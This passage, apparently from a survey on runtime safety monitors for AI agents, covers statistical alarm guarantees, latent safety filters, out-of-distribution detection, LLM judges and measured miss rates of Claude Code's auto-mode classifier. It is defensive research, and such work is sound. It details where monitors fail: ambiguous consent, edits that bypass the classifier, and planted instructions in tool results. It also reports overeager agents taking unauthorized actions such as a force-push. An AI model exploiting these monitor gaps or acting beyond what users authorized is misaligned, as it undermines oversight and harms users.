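In a simulation of two robots that had to avoid a collision, a monitor that used single estimates underestimated the risk in almost half of the runs, though usually only slightly. The monitor that used ranges almost always overestimated it. The difference was larger in a test where some states were very rarely visited. The single estimates for those states came from a handful of samples and sometimes made a high risk look low. The ranges stayed wide, and the reported risk stayed high.

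The monitor with ranges, although cautious, underestimated the risk in some runs when Skurka and colleagues made a model of snakes and ladders too coarse by withholding some of its variables. On an airport model with 10,760 states, every learned monitor was far from the ideal. The researchers suspect that they stopped the learning too early and that violations were too rare.

### Sampling the agent's next steps

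A monitor can also predict an agent's behavior by asking the same language model what it would do next. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, generate several possible continuations of the current run, each three steps long, and calculate the share that break a rule. If the share is too high, the monitor intervenes in one of three ways:

- It generates five candidate actions and picks the one with the fewest predicted violations.
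- It adds a reminder of the rule at risk to the prompt.
- It takes the next action from a copy of the model whose prompt contains only the rules and not the task.

The tests used agents that delivered packages by truck, cooked meals or did simple science experiments in text-based simulations, with 40 runs per method. The agents had the rules in their prompts at every step but sometimes broke them. In every combination of model and environment, at least one of the three interventions reduced violations, though by varying amounts. The agents' task rewards did not fall significantly, but 40 runs may have been too few to detect a small loss. A developer would also have to find out which intervention works for a particular agent.

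This method needs no training runs, and it adapts immediately when the developers replace the language model. But its forecasts cover only three steps and assume that the agent receives no new input, such as an email, during them. It also easily misses unlikely actions. If an agent has a 1% chance of breaking a rule in the next three steps, 20 sampled continuations will all look safe about 82% of the time.

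Alamdari and colleagues also prove that their monitor never wrongly reports a rule violation if it receives a correct description of each step. This guarantee covers detecting violations, not predicting them. Language models described the steps with 87% to 99% accuracy in the cooking and science tasks, but only 77% to 79% in the trucking task.

### A guarantee over many runs

*Conformal prediction* sets an alarm threshold without a model of the agent's behavior. Suppose the office has records of 99 runs in which the agent overspent, and a monitor gives each step a risk score. For each run, the designers find the highest score from the period when they could still have prevented the overspending. They set the alarm at the fifth-lowest of these 99 scores. If the next run that is heading for overspending comes from the same source as the 99, then

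Pr(the monitor misses it) ≤ 5%.

The limit on misses holds because the new failing run brings the total to 100 and is equally likely to have any rank among them. The monitor misses it only if its score is among the lowest five. In general, with n failing runs and a permitted miss rate of α, the designers set the threshold at the score with rank α(n + 1), rounded down, counting from the lowest. The limit holds even if the scores are poor, but poor scores lead to a low threshold and many false alarms. According to *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), an extension called conformal risk control can limit the average of other kinds of loss in the same way.

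A monitor's miss rate must be calculated only from scores produced while there was still time to act. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) counts an unsafe sequence as detected if the alarm sounds at any step, and measures the delay separately. By that count, a monitor can have a low miss rate even if its alarms come too late.

The 5% is an average and may not apply to a particular run. Suppose nine in ten failing runs involve careless shopping, which the monitor always catches. The rest involve a fraudulent email, and the monitor misses half of those. The overall miss rate is 5%, but if a fraudulent email has just arrived, the relevant rate is 50%. The 5% is also an average over the possible sets of 99 records, so an unlucky set may produce a threshold with a true miss rate of 7% or 8%. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) similarly argues, for specialized models, that a guarantee averaged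 over a pooled population is the wrong target for a single deployment.

### Alarms for a system under constant observation

People who supervise an agent for months need a different guarantee. If they repeat an ordinary statistical test with a 5% false alarm rate after every run, they will almost certainly get a false alarm eventually. *Anytime-valid* methods limit the probability of ever getting a false alarm, no matter how many times the test is repeated.

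The version in *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) uses a running score M, which starts at 1, can't be negative and rises when the observed harm exceeds an acceptable level. As long as the risk is acceptable, the expected value of M after the next step must be no higher than its present value, whatever has happened so far. It follows that

Pr(M ever reaches 1/δ) ≤ δ.

With δ = 0.05, the alarm sounds when M reaches 20. If the risk remains acceptable, the chance of ever getting a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the system runs and however often people check.

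Similarly, a gambler who starts with 1 unit and makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding 20. Suppose the office tolerates overspending in 10% of runs. It could multiply M by 2.8 after each run that overspends and by 0.8 after every other run. If exactly 10% of runs overspend, the average factor is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the bet is fair. Three overspending runs in a row would raise M from 1 to about 22 and set off the alarm.

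This alarm sounds after someone has recognized three failures. It is a good way to notice that a deployment has become less safe, but it can't prevent the first disaster. *E-valuator* (2025) applies the same kind of test to the scores of each step within a single run, so the alarm can sound before the run ends. It too limits false alarms. Limiting misses is harder because it requires examples of failure, which are scarcer than safe runs in most deployments.

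Some methods also limit how often people have to check outcomes. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) describes one that combines a few verified outcomes with many artificial ones to calculate a lower bound on the current risk. An alarm based on a lower bound sounds only when there is strong evidence of danger. A more cautious system can use an upper bound and intervene until there is strong evidence of safety. However, *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) notes that a wide bound can trigger the fallback even when the actual risk is acceptable.

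### How interventions spoil the data

Conformal guarantees fail if new runs differ systematically from the recorded ones. Some differences come from outside the system, such as new prices or new kinds of fraud, but the monitor can cause them too.

Suppose the spending monitor warns the agent whenever it enters the high state, and the agent then stops overspending. After a few months, the developers retrain the chain on recent runs. In 50 steps from the high state, the agent stayed there in 20, finished in 30 and never overspent. As calculated earlier, the smoothed risk is now 3%, so the probability of staying safe is 97%. This is well above the 90% threshold, so the monitor stops warning the agent and the overspending returns. The data accurately described how the agent behaved with warnings, but the developers needed to know how it would behave without them.

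When a monitor halts a run, nobody finds out whether the run would have failed, so a monitor that halts 100 safe runs leaves a similar record to one that halts 100 dangerous runs. Developers could learn more by continuing some halted runs in a sandbox, or by letting a random sample of low-stakes runs proceed despite the alarm, but neither method is suitable for learning about irreversible harm in real use.

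*Conformal Selective Acting* considers models that keep learning from feedback after deployment. A test calibrated on one version of such a model doesn't carry over to the next, because each update changes the distribution of scores. Running a test afterwards on the outputs the system selected for release is also invalid. The paper proposes an anytime-valid test in which the rule for handling each new result is set before the result is seen, using only past information. The bets in the spending example meet this condition, because the office fixes the factors 2.8 and 0.8 in advance.

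### Rare catastrophes

Koohestani (2025), in *AgentGuard*, argues that developers should ask how likely an agent is to fail within a given time or budget, instead of whether it will fail. A proof made before deployment rests on fixed assumptions, while agents adapt to changing surroundings. AgentGuard therefore updates its model, a *Markov decision process*, while the agent works. This kind of model extends a Markov chain by separating the agent's choices from their uncertain results.

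Koohestani's example is an agent that repairs software. AgentGuard can use the model to estimate the chance of a successful repair and how many more attempts it will take. A very high number suggests that the agent is stuck in a loop and that someone should stop it. The system is a proof of concept, and developers have to define its states by hand. Koohestani acknowledges that runtime verification can't prove anything about paths that nobody has observed. If AgentGuard also intervenes automatically, it will learn from runs that its own interventions have changed.

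The argument is convincing for failures that are frequent and do little harm. An agent that gets stuck every day soon provides enough examples for a good estimate, but catastrophes are too rare to do so. After 1,000 independent runs without a catastrophe, the developers can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.3%. They would need at least 999 recorded failures to guarantee a miss rate of 0.1% by the conformal method, but there should be no recorded cases of a disaster that must never happen.

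Advocates of Markov models partly answer this by noting that a rare event may consist of more common ones. If a disaster requires four mishaps in a row and each has a 1 in 30 chance, it happens about once in 810,000 runs. A few thousand runs are too few to measure that rate directly, but they are enough to estimate the chance of each mishap.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if, given the model's current state, the chance of the next mishap doesn't depend on what caused the previous one. Suppose an attacker causes all four mishaps in 1 run in 1,000. The disaster is then about 800 times as likely as the model predicts, but each mishap's count hardly changes. An agent that deliberately worked toward the disaster would have the same effect.

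Developers can also produce failures on purpose, in a simulator or with staged attacks, and train the monitor on those, but a conformal guarantee would then cover only failures like the ones they produced. Ranges of probabilities are safer in one respect, because the reported risk stays high wherever data are scarce. The extra alarms may be acceptable if such states are uncommon and the fallback causes little disruption. But the ranges express only uncertainty about transitions between states in the model, so they do not protect against a danger that the designers' questions about the situation left out.

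## What can be detected when the unsafe states are poorly specified?

Every guarantee described so far depends on someone stating which states are unsafe. One sentence is enough to do this for a budget, but most of what people want from an office agent is harder to write down.

Sometimes nobody anticipated the harm. The office has rules about money and secret files but none about surveys, and the agent gets a discount by entering every employee's home address in a shop's customer survey.

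Other rules contain a vague threshold. "Ask before making an unusually large purchase" clearly applies to a car and not to a pen, but it is unclear whether it applies to a chair.

A rule can also be clear but depend on information the monitor doesn't have. For example, a monitor can't apply the rule "Delete only your own files" if it has only the file names and no record of who owns each file.

People may also disagree. The office manager wants the cheapest paper, while a colleague objects to any order from a company that mistreats its workers. Both can classify every purchase without hesitation, but their classifications differ. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) measures a policy's ambiguity by how differently stakeholders would classify concrete actions under it.

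In other cases, steps that are harmless individually are dangerous together. For example, the agent might tell a courier that the office closes early on Friday, an electrician that the burglar alarm is broken, and a shop that ten new laptops have arrived. Anyone who collects all three messages would know when to break in. A monitor that keeps a record of past steps can enforce rules about sequences, like the earlier rule about uploads, but only after someone has worked out which combinations are dangerous.

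### Guarding against every candidate

Suppose the designers can't say which states are unsafe but can list several candidates for the unsafe set, one of which is correct. The monitor flags some set of states.

- To miss nothing, whichever candidate is correct, it has to flag every state that belongs to at least one candidate. This is the union of the candidates.
- To avoid every needless alarm, it may flag only states that belong to all the candidates. This is their intersection.

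If the candidate sets of unsafe states differ, their union is larger than their intersection, so no monitor can avoid both misses and false alarms under every candidate. When the system reaches a state that one candidate includes and another leaves out, flagging it is a false alarm under the second, and letting it through is a miss under the first. The monitor may make no error under the correct candidate, but its designers can't know this. A faster monitor or a better forecast of the agent's behavior wouldn't help, because neither rules out a candidate.

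Suppose the spending agent's designers know only that the budget is between 60 and 100 units. When the limit was 100, the alarm had to sound above 75, a margin of 25 units. The same margin lowers the threshold to 35 if the limit is 60.

| Alarm sounds above | If the limit is 60 | If the limit is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | The agent stays within it | The agent leaves at least 40 units unspent |
| 55 | The agent may overspend by 20 | The agent leaves at least 20 units unspent |
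| 75 | The agent may overspend by 40 | The agent stays within it |

Only the threshold of 35 guarantees that the agent never overspends. The guarantee holds for every limit in the stated range, but not if the manager's real limit is 50. A gate doesn't need the 25-unit margin, but its designers still have to decide how it should handle totals between 61 and 100.

In this example, guarding against the union is no stricter than guarding against the lowest limit. Other unions are much more restrictive. Suppose the office has only ever used one supplier. One plausible rule forbids buying from unfamiliar shops, to prevent fraud. Another forbids buying from the usual supplier, because it belongs to the manager's brother. Either rule alone allows plenty of purchases, but a monitor that enforces both blocks all of them.

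Designers can also weigh the two errors against each other. If all limits between 60 and 100 are equally likely, a total of t exceeds the limit with probability (t − 60)/40. If overspending is ten times as bad as a needless refusal, a gate should refuse when this probability exceeds 1 in 11, so it allows a total of 63 and refuses 64. This rule is reasonable, but it no longer guarantees that the agent stays within the limit, and someone has to supply the probabilities and the factor of ten.

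Eliminating candidates is usually better. If the manager confirms by phone that 80 units would be fine, the alarm threshold rises from 35 to 55. The most useful questions are about cases that one candidate allows and another forbids. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* generates such cases with a language model, which takes two versions of a policy and writes short scenarios that comply with the first but violate the second.

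Many current monitors for AI agents seem to err on the side of counting too many states as unsafe. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that between 39% and 58% of the alarms from mainstream monitors concerned safe runs. This share depends on how many of the tested runs were unsafe, and it would be even larger in ordinary use, where unsafe runs are probably rarer.

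### When safe and unsafe cases look alike

A monitor can't get both cases right when they look identical to it but need different answers, such as deleting the agent's own file and deleting a colleague's. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) calculated how much this limitation worsens a monitor's performance.

The robots in the study plan with a world model, which in robotics means a neural network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers and predicts how the numbers will change after each action. The list is called the *latent state*, and it may be the only information a safety filter receives about the situation.

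Mootz and colleagues sorted recorded actions into cells, each containing similar latent states and similar actions. They defined the *overlap* as the share of safe actions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts none of the recorded unsafe actions has to refuse all the safe actions in those cells too. The overlap is therefore the smallest share of safe actions that such a filter can refuse.

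In their test, a simulated ball had to get through a maze without touching the walls or a block. The block was in a different place each time but always in the camera's view. The researchers compared three sources of information for the filter and adjusted each filter to miss about 2% of unsafe actions. These filters could make different decisions within a cell, so they could refuse less than the overlap.

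| Source of the filter's information | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block collisions missed | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary world model | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| World model also trained on safety labels | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate network trained only on safety labels | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

The ordinary world model had discarded information about the block. In 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, its filter never distinguished the safe scene from the unsafe one, while the separate network's filter did so in 86% of pairs. The ordinary model's filter still met its overall 2% target because most collisions involved walls, which it could predict from the ball's position and speed.

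With no filter, the ball also reached 72% of its goals, but 37% of all runs ended against a wall and 11% against the block. The separate network's filter reduced these figures to 6% and 1%. The results come from a single simulated maze, so the percentages may not carry over to other tasks. The theorem about overlap is not limited to this maze and applies equally to monitors for robots and office agents.

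### Learning the unsafe set from examples

People can often recognize a failure that they can't define. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, used this ability to build *latent safety filters*, which work as follows:

1. The researchers train a world model on recordings of the robot.
2. They label the recorded images as safe or failed, and a classifier learns to tell the two apart from the latent state.
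3. The filter practices inside the world model's predictions and learns a safety value, as defined earlier, for each latent state.
4. When the robot is about to act, the filter predicts the next latent state. If its safety value is too low, the filter substitutes a safer action.

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated car for which they could calculate the correct answers. Using images and the car's heading, the filter classified an unsafe state as safe in 0.3% of cases and a safe state as unsafe in 2.1%. It was almost as accurate as a filter given the car's exact position.

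In a second simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking them over. The filter reduced the share of runs with a fallen block from 36% to 20%, and the robot completed all the other runs safely. In one recording, the classifier detected a failure at step 28, when the red blocks had fallen, but the safety value became negative at step 14, when they began to tip. The filter had learned to recognize impending failures from labels that described only completed ones.

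The researchers then had a real robot arm pick up an open bag of Skittles. It would be very hard to write an equation for when candy falls out of a soft bag, but anyone can see a spill. They trained the filter on 1,300 recordings, including 150 in which a person operating the arm spilled candy on purpose. A badly trained robot spilled candy in 11 of 15 attempts without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. In three of those four, only one Skittle fell out.

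The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colors and with a black cloth on the table, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bags, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the system recognized the new bags as similar objects but had never learned how they move. They acknowledge that even a perfectly calculated filter would offer assurance only relative to the recordings and labels it learned from. The world model also needs some examples of failure, which are easy to collect by spilling candy but impractical to collect by repeatedly deleting a company's customer database.

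In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) extended the method to unfamiliar situations. Their filter guards against both the learned failures and any situation in which the world model's predictions are unreliable. To find such situations, they train several networks to make the same prediction and measure how much the networks disagree. In a simulated task, a robot had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three.

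| Filter | Succeeded safely | Failed | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Original latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Filter that also avoids unfamiliar situations | 72% | 20% | 8% |

The larger union prevented a third of the remaining failures, but it also led to more interventions and more unfinished tasks. With a cruder measure of disagreement, failures fell to 18%, but 28% of runs never finished.

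Seo and colleagues set the disagreement threshold by conformal prediction, the calibration method described in the previous section, but they had only familiar runs to calibrate it on. Their guarantee therefore limits how often the filter mistakes a familiar run for an unfamiliar one, but not how often it misses an unfamiliar run. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a related method, which tracks the world model's recent prediction errors and assumes the worst error consistent with that record.

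Correct labels can't make up for information the sensors don't capture, either. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax overheated. A safety filter with an infrared camera succeeded in all 20 trials. A filter with only an ordinary camera failed 85% of the time, although its training labels were correct. A simple classifier using the ordinary images got 87% of the labels right, but mostly because the pan was usually safe, so its accuracy partly hid the problem. The paper estimates that the images removed only 22% of the uncertainty about the label.

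Kim and colleagues distinguish this problem, in which the monitor can't detect whether the system is unsafe now, from one in which it can detect a failure but not predict it. In their second experiment, a robot tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. A camera could detect a spill but not whether the bottle was full. With only the camera, the estimated chance of a spill was below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one. With a touch sensor, this error occurred once.

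An office agent's monitor has the first problem if it can't determine who owns a file, and the second if it gets evidence of a wrong deletion only when the owner complains. Here the best remedy is often to supply the missing fact, since more labels would not help. For example, the gate could look up the file's owner before allowing a deletion.

### Flagging whatever is unusual

A monitor that flags everything unusual needs no examples of harm. Machine learning researchers call this *out-of-distribution detection*. The detector learns only from familiar inputs and must then recognize inputs from any other source.

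In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues studied when a system can learn from familiar examples to detect unfamiliar inputs. They call the task learnable if some method's error approaches the lowest achievable error as the number of familiar examples grows, for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs in a stated family. The task is not learnable if the family includes every possible combination.

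One obstacle is that safe and unsafe actions can overlap. Suppose the office sometimes orders gift cards for good reasons, and fraudsters also ask the agent to order them. Whether to flag such an order depends on how common fraud will be, which can't be estimated from a record of legitimate orders, however long.

Fang and colleagues showed that detection can be impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, for detectors of limited complexity that can accept infinitely many inputs. Detection is possible under narrower conditions, for instance if the number of possible inputs is finite and the detector is flexible enough. They concluded that nobody should expect a universal method. A longer version of the work, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), reports similar limits for detectors that only have to rank inputs from more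 to less familiar.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened the negative result by proving that lack of overlap isn't enough even with no limit on the detector's complexity, because infinitely many possibilities remain consistent with any finite set of examples. They also added more hopeful results, including one for a procedure that rejects any input that is unfamiliar under at least one possibility consistent with the examples. This is the union argument in another form, and the procedure never accepts an unfamiliar input.

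The monitor may accept very little beyond its examples of familiar inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri showed that it eventually accepts nearly all familiar inputs if a known minimum distance separates them from unfamiliar ones, because it can then accept everything within that distance of each example. But the designers can't say in advance how many examples they will need unless they also know that the familiar inputs lie within a region of limited size.

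This condition is plausible for photographs of very different objects but not for an agent's commands. On many computers, one extra space before an asterisk turns a command that deletes a few temporary files into one that deletes almost everything in the folder. An email with one wrong digit in an account number also looks much like a correct one.

A further problem is that detectors in common use don't directly measure whether an input is unfamiliar. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examines detectors built on ordinary classifiers. Some flag an input when the classifier has low confidence in its label, and others when the classifier's internal representation of the input is far from those of the training data. But a network trained only to tell cats from dogs may label an airplane a dog with high confidence, because its training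 never required the features that distinguish airplanes from dogs.

When Li and colleagues set uncertainty-based detectors to accept 95% of familiar images, the detectors also accepted over 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. In a test with text, they accepted more than 92% of unfamiliar examples. They also wrongly flagged familiar photographs that showed several objects, because having several possible labels raised the classifier's uncertainty.

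The usual remedies only partly helped. Larger models learned more useful features, but no detector based on even the largest model's features could get below 5% error. Combining several models measures uncertainty about what they have learned, and this uncertainty shrinks with more familiar data even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. Adding an "other" category worked only for inputs similar to the examples in it. A network trained to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other", could identify bottles and cans as "other" but not hamsters and mice.

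This last result is relevant to anomaly detectors for AI agents, because their developers often have to manufacture the anomalies. *TrajAD* (2026) creates them by altering good runs, and a detector trained on these did better than general-purpose language models. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) describes a detector that takes only 32 milliseconds and achieves F1 scores of 0.88 to 0.94 on synthetic tests, where F1 combines misses and false alarms and 1 is the best possible score. These results are encouraging for anomalies like the manufactured ones, but they may show little about how well the detectors catch other kinds.

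A monitor that perfectly detected unusual behavior would still not reliably detect unsafe behavior. It would flag an agent's first order of a birthday cake, which is harmless, and miss the next payment on a fraudulent subscription that the agent has paid every month for a year. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, found that very good results at detecting unfamiliar inputs can give a false impression of safety. They recommend judging monitors by how many of the system's errors they catch. For agents, flagging unusual behavior is a reasonable way to choose which runs a person should review, but it provides no guarantee about harm.

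### Specifying what is allowed

Designers can also block everything they have not explicitly allowed. For example, they could allow the agent only to buy paper, pens and toner from three named shops. The agent then can't fill in the survey, even though nobody thought to prohibit surveys. The inductive proof from the budget example works again, with "every completed action is on the list" as the invariant.

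This guarantee keeps the agent to the list, but the listed actions may still be harmful. If one of the three shops sells gift cards and the list allows anything from that shop, the agent can still buy them for a fraudster. Designers can make the entries narrower, but then more of the agent's actions are refused and somebody has to update the list more often. Ordering paper can also be harmful if the agent orders it for another company. If the designers are unsure which actions are safe and list only those that every candidate definition of "unsafe" allows, they are guarding against the union of those definitions.

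The loss of usefulness can be large because agents work in many steps. If a task takes 20 steps and each step is on the list with probability p, independently of the others, the agent finishes without a refusal with probability p²⁰.

| Share of needed steps on the list | Tasks finished without a refusal |
|---|---|
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.5% | 90% |

Real steps aren't independent, and an agent can sometimes find another way to complete a task, so these figures are only a rough guide. But they show why a list that looks almost complete can make an agent nearly useless. Designers can let more tasks finish by applying the list only to irreversible actions. If only one of the 20 steps is irreversible, a list that covers 95% of such steps lets 95% of tasks finish. Harm from the other 19 steps then has to be caught in time to reverse it.

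Mootz and colleagues measured a similar trade-off in the maze experiment. When they allowed their best filter to miss 20% of unsafe actions, it rejected 4% of safe ones. It rejected 16% when allowed to miss 2%, and 28% when allowed to miss 0.2%.

Learning which states are unsafe from good examples avoids the work of listing them but loses the guarantee. Seo and colleagues included a filter trained only on successful runs, which treated everything else as a potential failure. It failed in 28% of runs, compared with 20% for the filter trained on failures as well. Apparently, training without examples of failure put the boundary of what counted as similar to a success in the wrong place.

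### Letting a language model judge

A policy written in ordinary language can be much broader than a formal rule. Designers can give a language model the policy "The agent must not share personal information unless the manager has approved it" and ask whether a run complies. The model can use context and may flag the survey as a violation, even though the policy doesn't mention surveys.

An LLM judge's verdict can depend on policy wording that should make no difference. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) gave judges rewritten policies with the same meaning. In one case, an agent had looked up and paraphrased information from a public health website. A DeepSeek model judged the run safe all three times under the original policy, and safe again when the policy was in the passive voice. When the policy put the exception for authorized sharing first, the model judged the run unsafe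 on the grounds that the agent had shared the public material without verified authorization. One case can't show how often this happens, but it shows that repeating a test with the same wording can miss the instability.

Language models used as judges also tend to hide the vagueness of a policy. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses a US judge who asked a language model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as landscaping. The model answered yes without qualification, but answered no to other prompts. A court would ordinarily compare competing definitions and justify its choice, whereas the model chose one without mentioning that there were others.

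Detecting that a case is contested would be more useful for a monitor. Designers can test for this by giving the judge the same case under several wordings of the policy, or by giving the case to several different models. If all the judgments find a violation, the action is probably unsafe under every candidate definition, and the monitor can block it with little risk of a needless refusal. If the judgments differ, a person should decide. But agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because models trained on similar text may share the same mistakes.

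The judge provides no guarantee by itself. Designers can add a statistical one by having people label a sample of runs and using conformal prediction to set the alarm threshold. This limits how often the judge misses runs that those people would label unsafe, as long as new runs resemble the sample. The policy's wording affects the verdicts, so anyone who edits it has to repeat the calibration. If the manager and the colleague disagree about paper suppliers, the guarantee applies only to the judgments of whichever of them labeled the runs.

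### Harms that nobody listed

None of these guarantees covers a harm that the agent can cause through allowed actions and that appears in neither the labels nor the candidates. A monitor may still catch such a harm if it produces an unusual pattern or falls under a broadly worded policy, but nobody can calculate the chance of that in advance.

Designers can, however, limit the size of some harms without knowing what they will be. A gate that enforces a budget of 100 units also caps what the agent can lose to a type of fraud no one has invented yet. If the office keeps deleted files for 30 days, people have 30 days to notice a mistaken deletion, even one that no rule forbade. These limits cover only money that passes through the gate and files the office can restore, so they would not have kept the employees' home addresses private.

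## How often do the monitors on today's AI agents miss unsafe actions?

Developers have to measure how many of an agent's unsafe actions a language model monitor misses, because there is no guaranteed limit. Detailed figures are public for auto mode, a feature of Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code. Claude Code runs commands on its user's computer, so it can delete files, change shared systems and send data to other people.

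By default, Claude Code originally asked users to approve commands and file changes. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these requests and tended to pay less attention to them over time. In auto mode, a second language model makes most of these decisions and can block an action before it runs.

### How auto mode works

Auto mode sorts the agent's actions into three tiers:

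1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead without a check. So do actions that match a narrow rule set by the user, such as permission to run a code formatter.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, because programmers normally keep earlier versions and can review the changes afterwards.
3. A classifier, which is a language model with written instructions, judges everything else. This includes most commands, web requests, connections to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

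The classifier first does a quick check, answering only yes or no, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If that check flags the action, the classifier judges the same material again, reasoning step by step. Most actions pass the quick check, so the slower and more expensive reasoning is rarely needed.

The default instructions contain more than 20 rules for blocking actions such as permanently destroying data, sending internal data outside, turning off logs or skipping a review on shared systems. The classifier must also treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorized until the user approves it. The question "Can we fix this?" does not count as approval.

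The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that they can't mislead the classifier. It also removes the contents of web pages, files and other tool results, where an attacker might have planted instructions. When Anthropic included both, the classifier did worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's wishes.

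Because of this choice, if the user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job ID or made it up. A separate detector scans tool results for planted instructions and warns the agent about them, but it doesn't pass the results on to the classifier.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to do the task. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode stops the agent and prompts the user.

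### The results from March 2026

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The first consisted of 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' work. The second contained 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent was trying to help but did something dangerous that the user hadn't authorized. The third contained 1,000 artificial attempts to send confidential data to outsiders.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
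|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick and careful checks together | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Auto mode uses both checks, so its false alarm rate was 0.4% and its miss rate on overeager actions was 17%, or about 9 of the 52. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 9% to 30%.

The interval accounts only for chance. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the set leaves out any harm that nobody noticed. It also used its collection of overeager actions to tune the quick check and choose what information the classifier receives. A monitor usually does better on the cases its developers used to tune it than on new ones, so the true miss rate may be higher than 17%.

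Most of the misses happened at the careful check. The quick check missed 6.6% of the overeager actions, and the careful check then allowed about another 10% of them that the quick check had flagged. This is consistent with Anthropic's finding that, in most of the misses, the classifier identified the danger correctly but was wrong about whether the user had consented.

In one example, the request was "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of changes to a program), and the agent responded with a force-push, a command that can overwrite the code's history. The request didn't mention a force-push, but the classifier treated the request as permission for one. In the office example, the manager might say "Clear out the old orders", and the agent might cancel some that are still on their way. Knowing that a cancellation is irreversible doesn't settle what the manager meant by "old", a vague rule like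 those discussed in the previous section. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no version that helped more than it hurt.

In a later experiment, *Ajar* (2026) compares several defenses for AI agents by recording which tool calls each one allows. Auto mode allowed some calls and denied others when the instruction to make them was in the agent's background instructions, but it allowed every call when the same instruction was in the user's message. This is reasonable if the user really wants the action, but an accurate verdict then depends on the classifier reading the request correctly.

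### A test with ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) is the first independent evaluation of auto mode. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests for routine work on computer systems. Each request makes the user's goal clear but leaves open which items the agent may change, how far the effects may spread or how much risk is acceptable. The agents responded with 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81% of the unsafe ones (95% confidence interval 74% to 87%).

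Two separate problems produced this figure. Of the 253 actions, 36.8% were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without consulting the classifier. The classifier judged the other 160 and missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones among them. Together these percentages imply the following breakdown:

| What happened to the unsafe action | Out of every 100 |
|---|---|
| It never reached the classifier | 36 |
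| The classifier judged it and allowed it | 45 |
| The classifier blocked it | 19 |

A better classifier could help with the 45 but not with the 36, which are a failure of complete mediation. Anthropic left project files out on purpose, assuming that people can review and reverse the edits. This is often true of program code, but a project file can also control a system outside the project, which may change before anyone reviews the edit. The miss rate was highest in clean-up tasks, at 92.9%.

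A monitor's miss rate depends on the cases it is tested on, so the 81% is consistent with Anthropic's 17%, and Ji and colleagues don't claim otherwise. For example, a monitor might miss 5% of clear-cut unsafe actions and 70% of ambiguous ones. It would then miss about 17% of the unsafe actions in a test where 18% of them were ambiguous, and 70% in a test where all of them were. Every request in AmPermBench leaves room for doubt about consent, and Anthropic had already identified such doubt as the classifier's main weakness.

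The classifier also blocked 31.9% of the safe actions it judged in AmPermBench, compared with 0.4% in Anthropic's ordinary traffic. Making it stricter would not have been an easy solution, because the ambiguous requests led it both to miss unsafe actions and to block safe ones. The ambiguity also leaves the benchmark's own labels open to dispute. Still, the 81% miss rate is probably more relevant than the 17% rate to someone who gives an agent vague instructions about important systems.

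### How auto mode compares with people

Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was a substantial improvement on having no checks, but arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviewed every action. A later experiment, reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), suggests that few people review so carefully. In the experiment, 1,053 paid professional testers worked on programming tasks in a specially prepared environment and approved or refused the agent's requests. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it.

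The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the full comparison:

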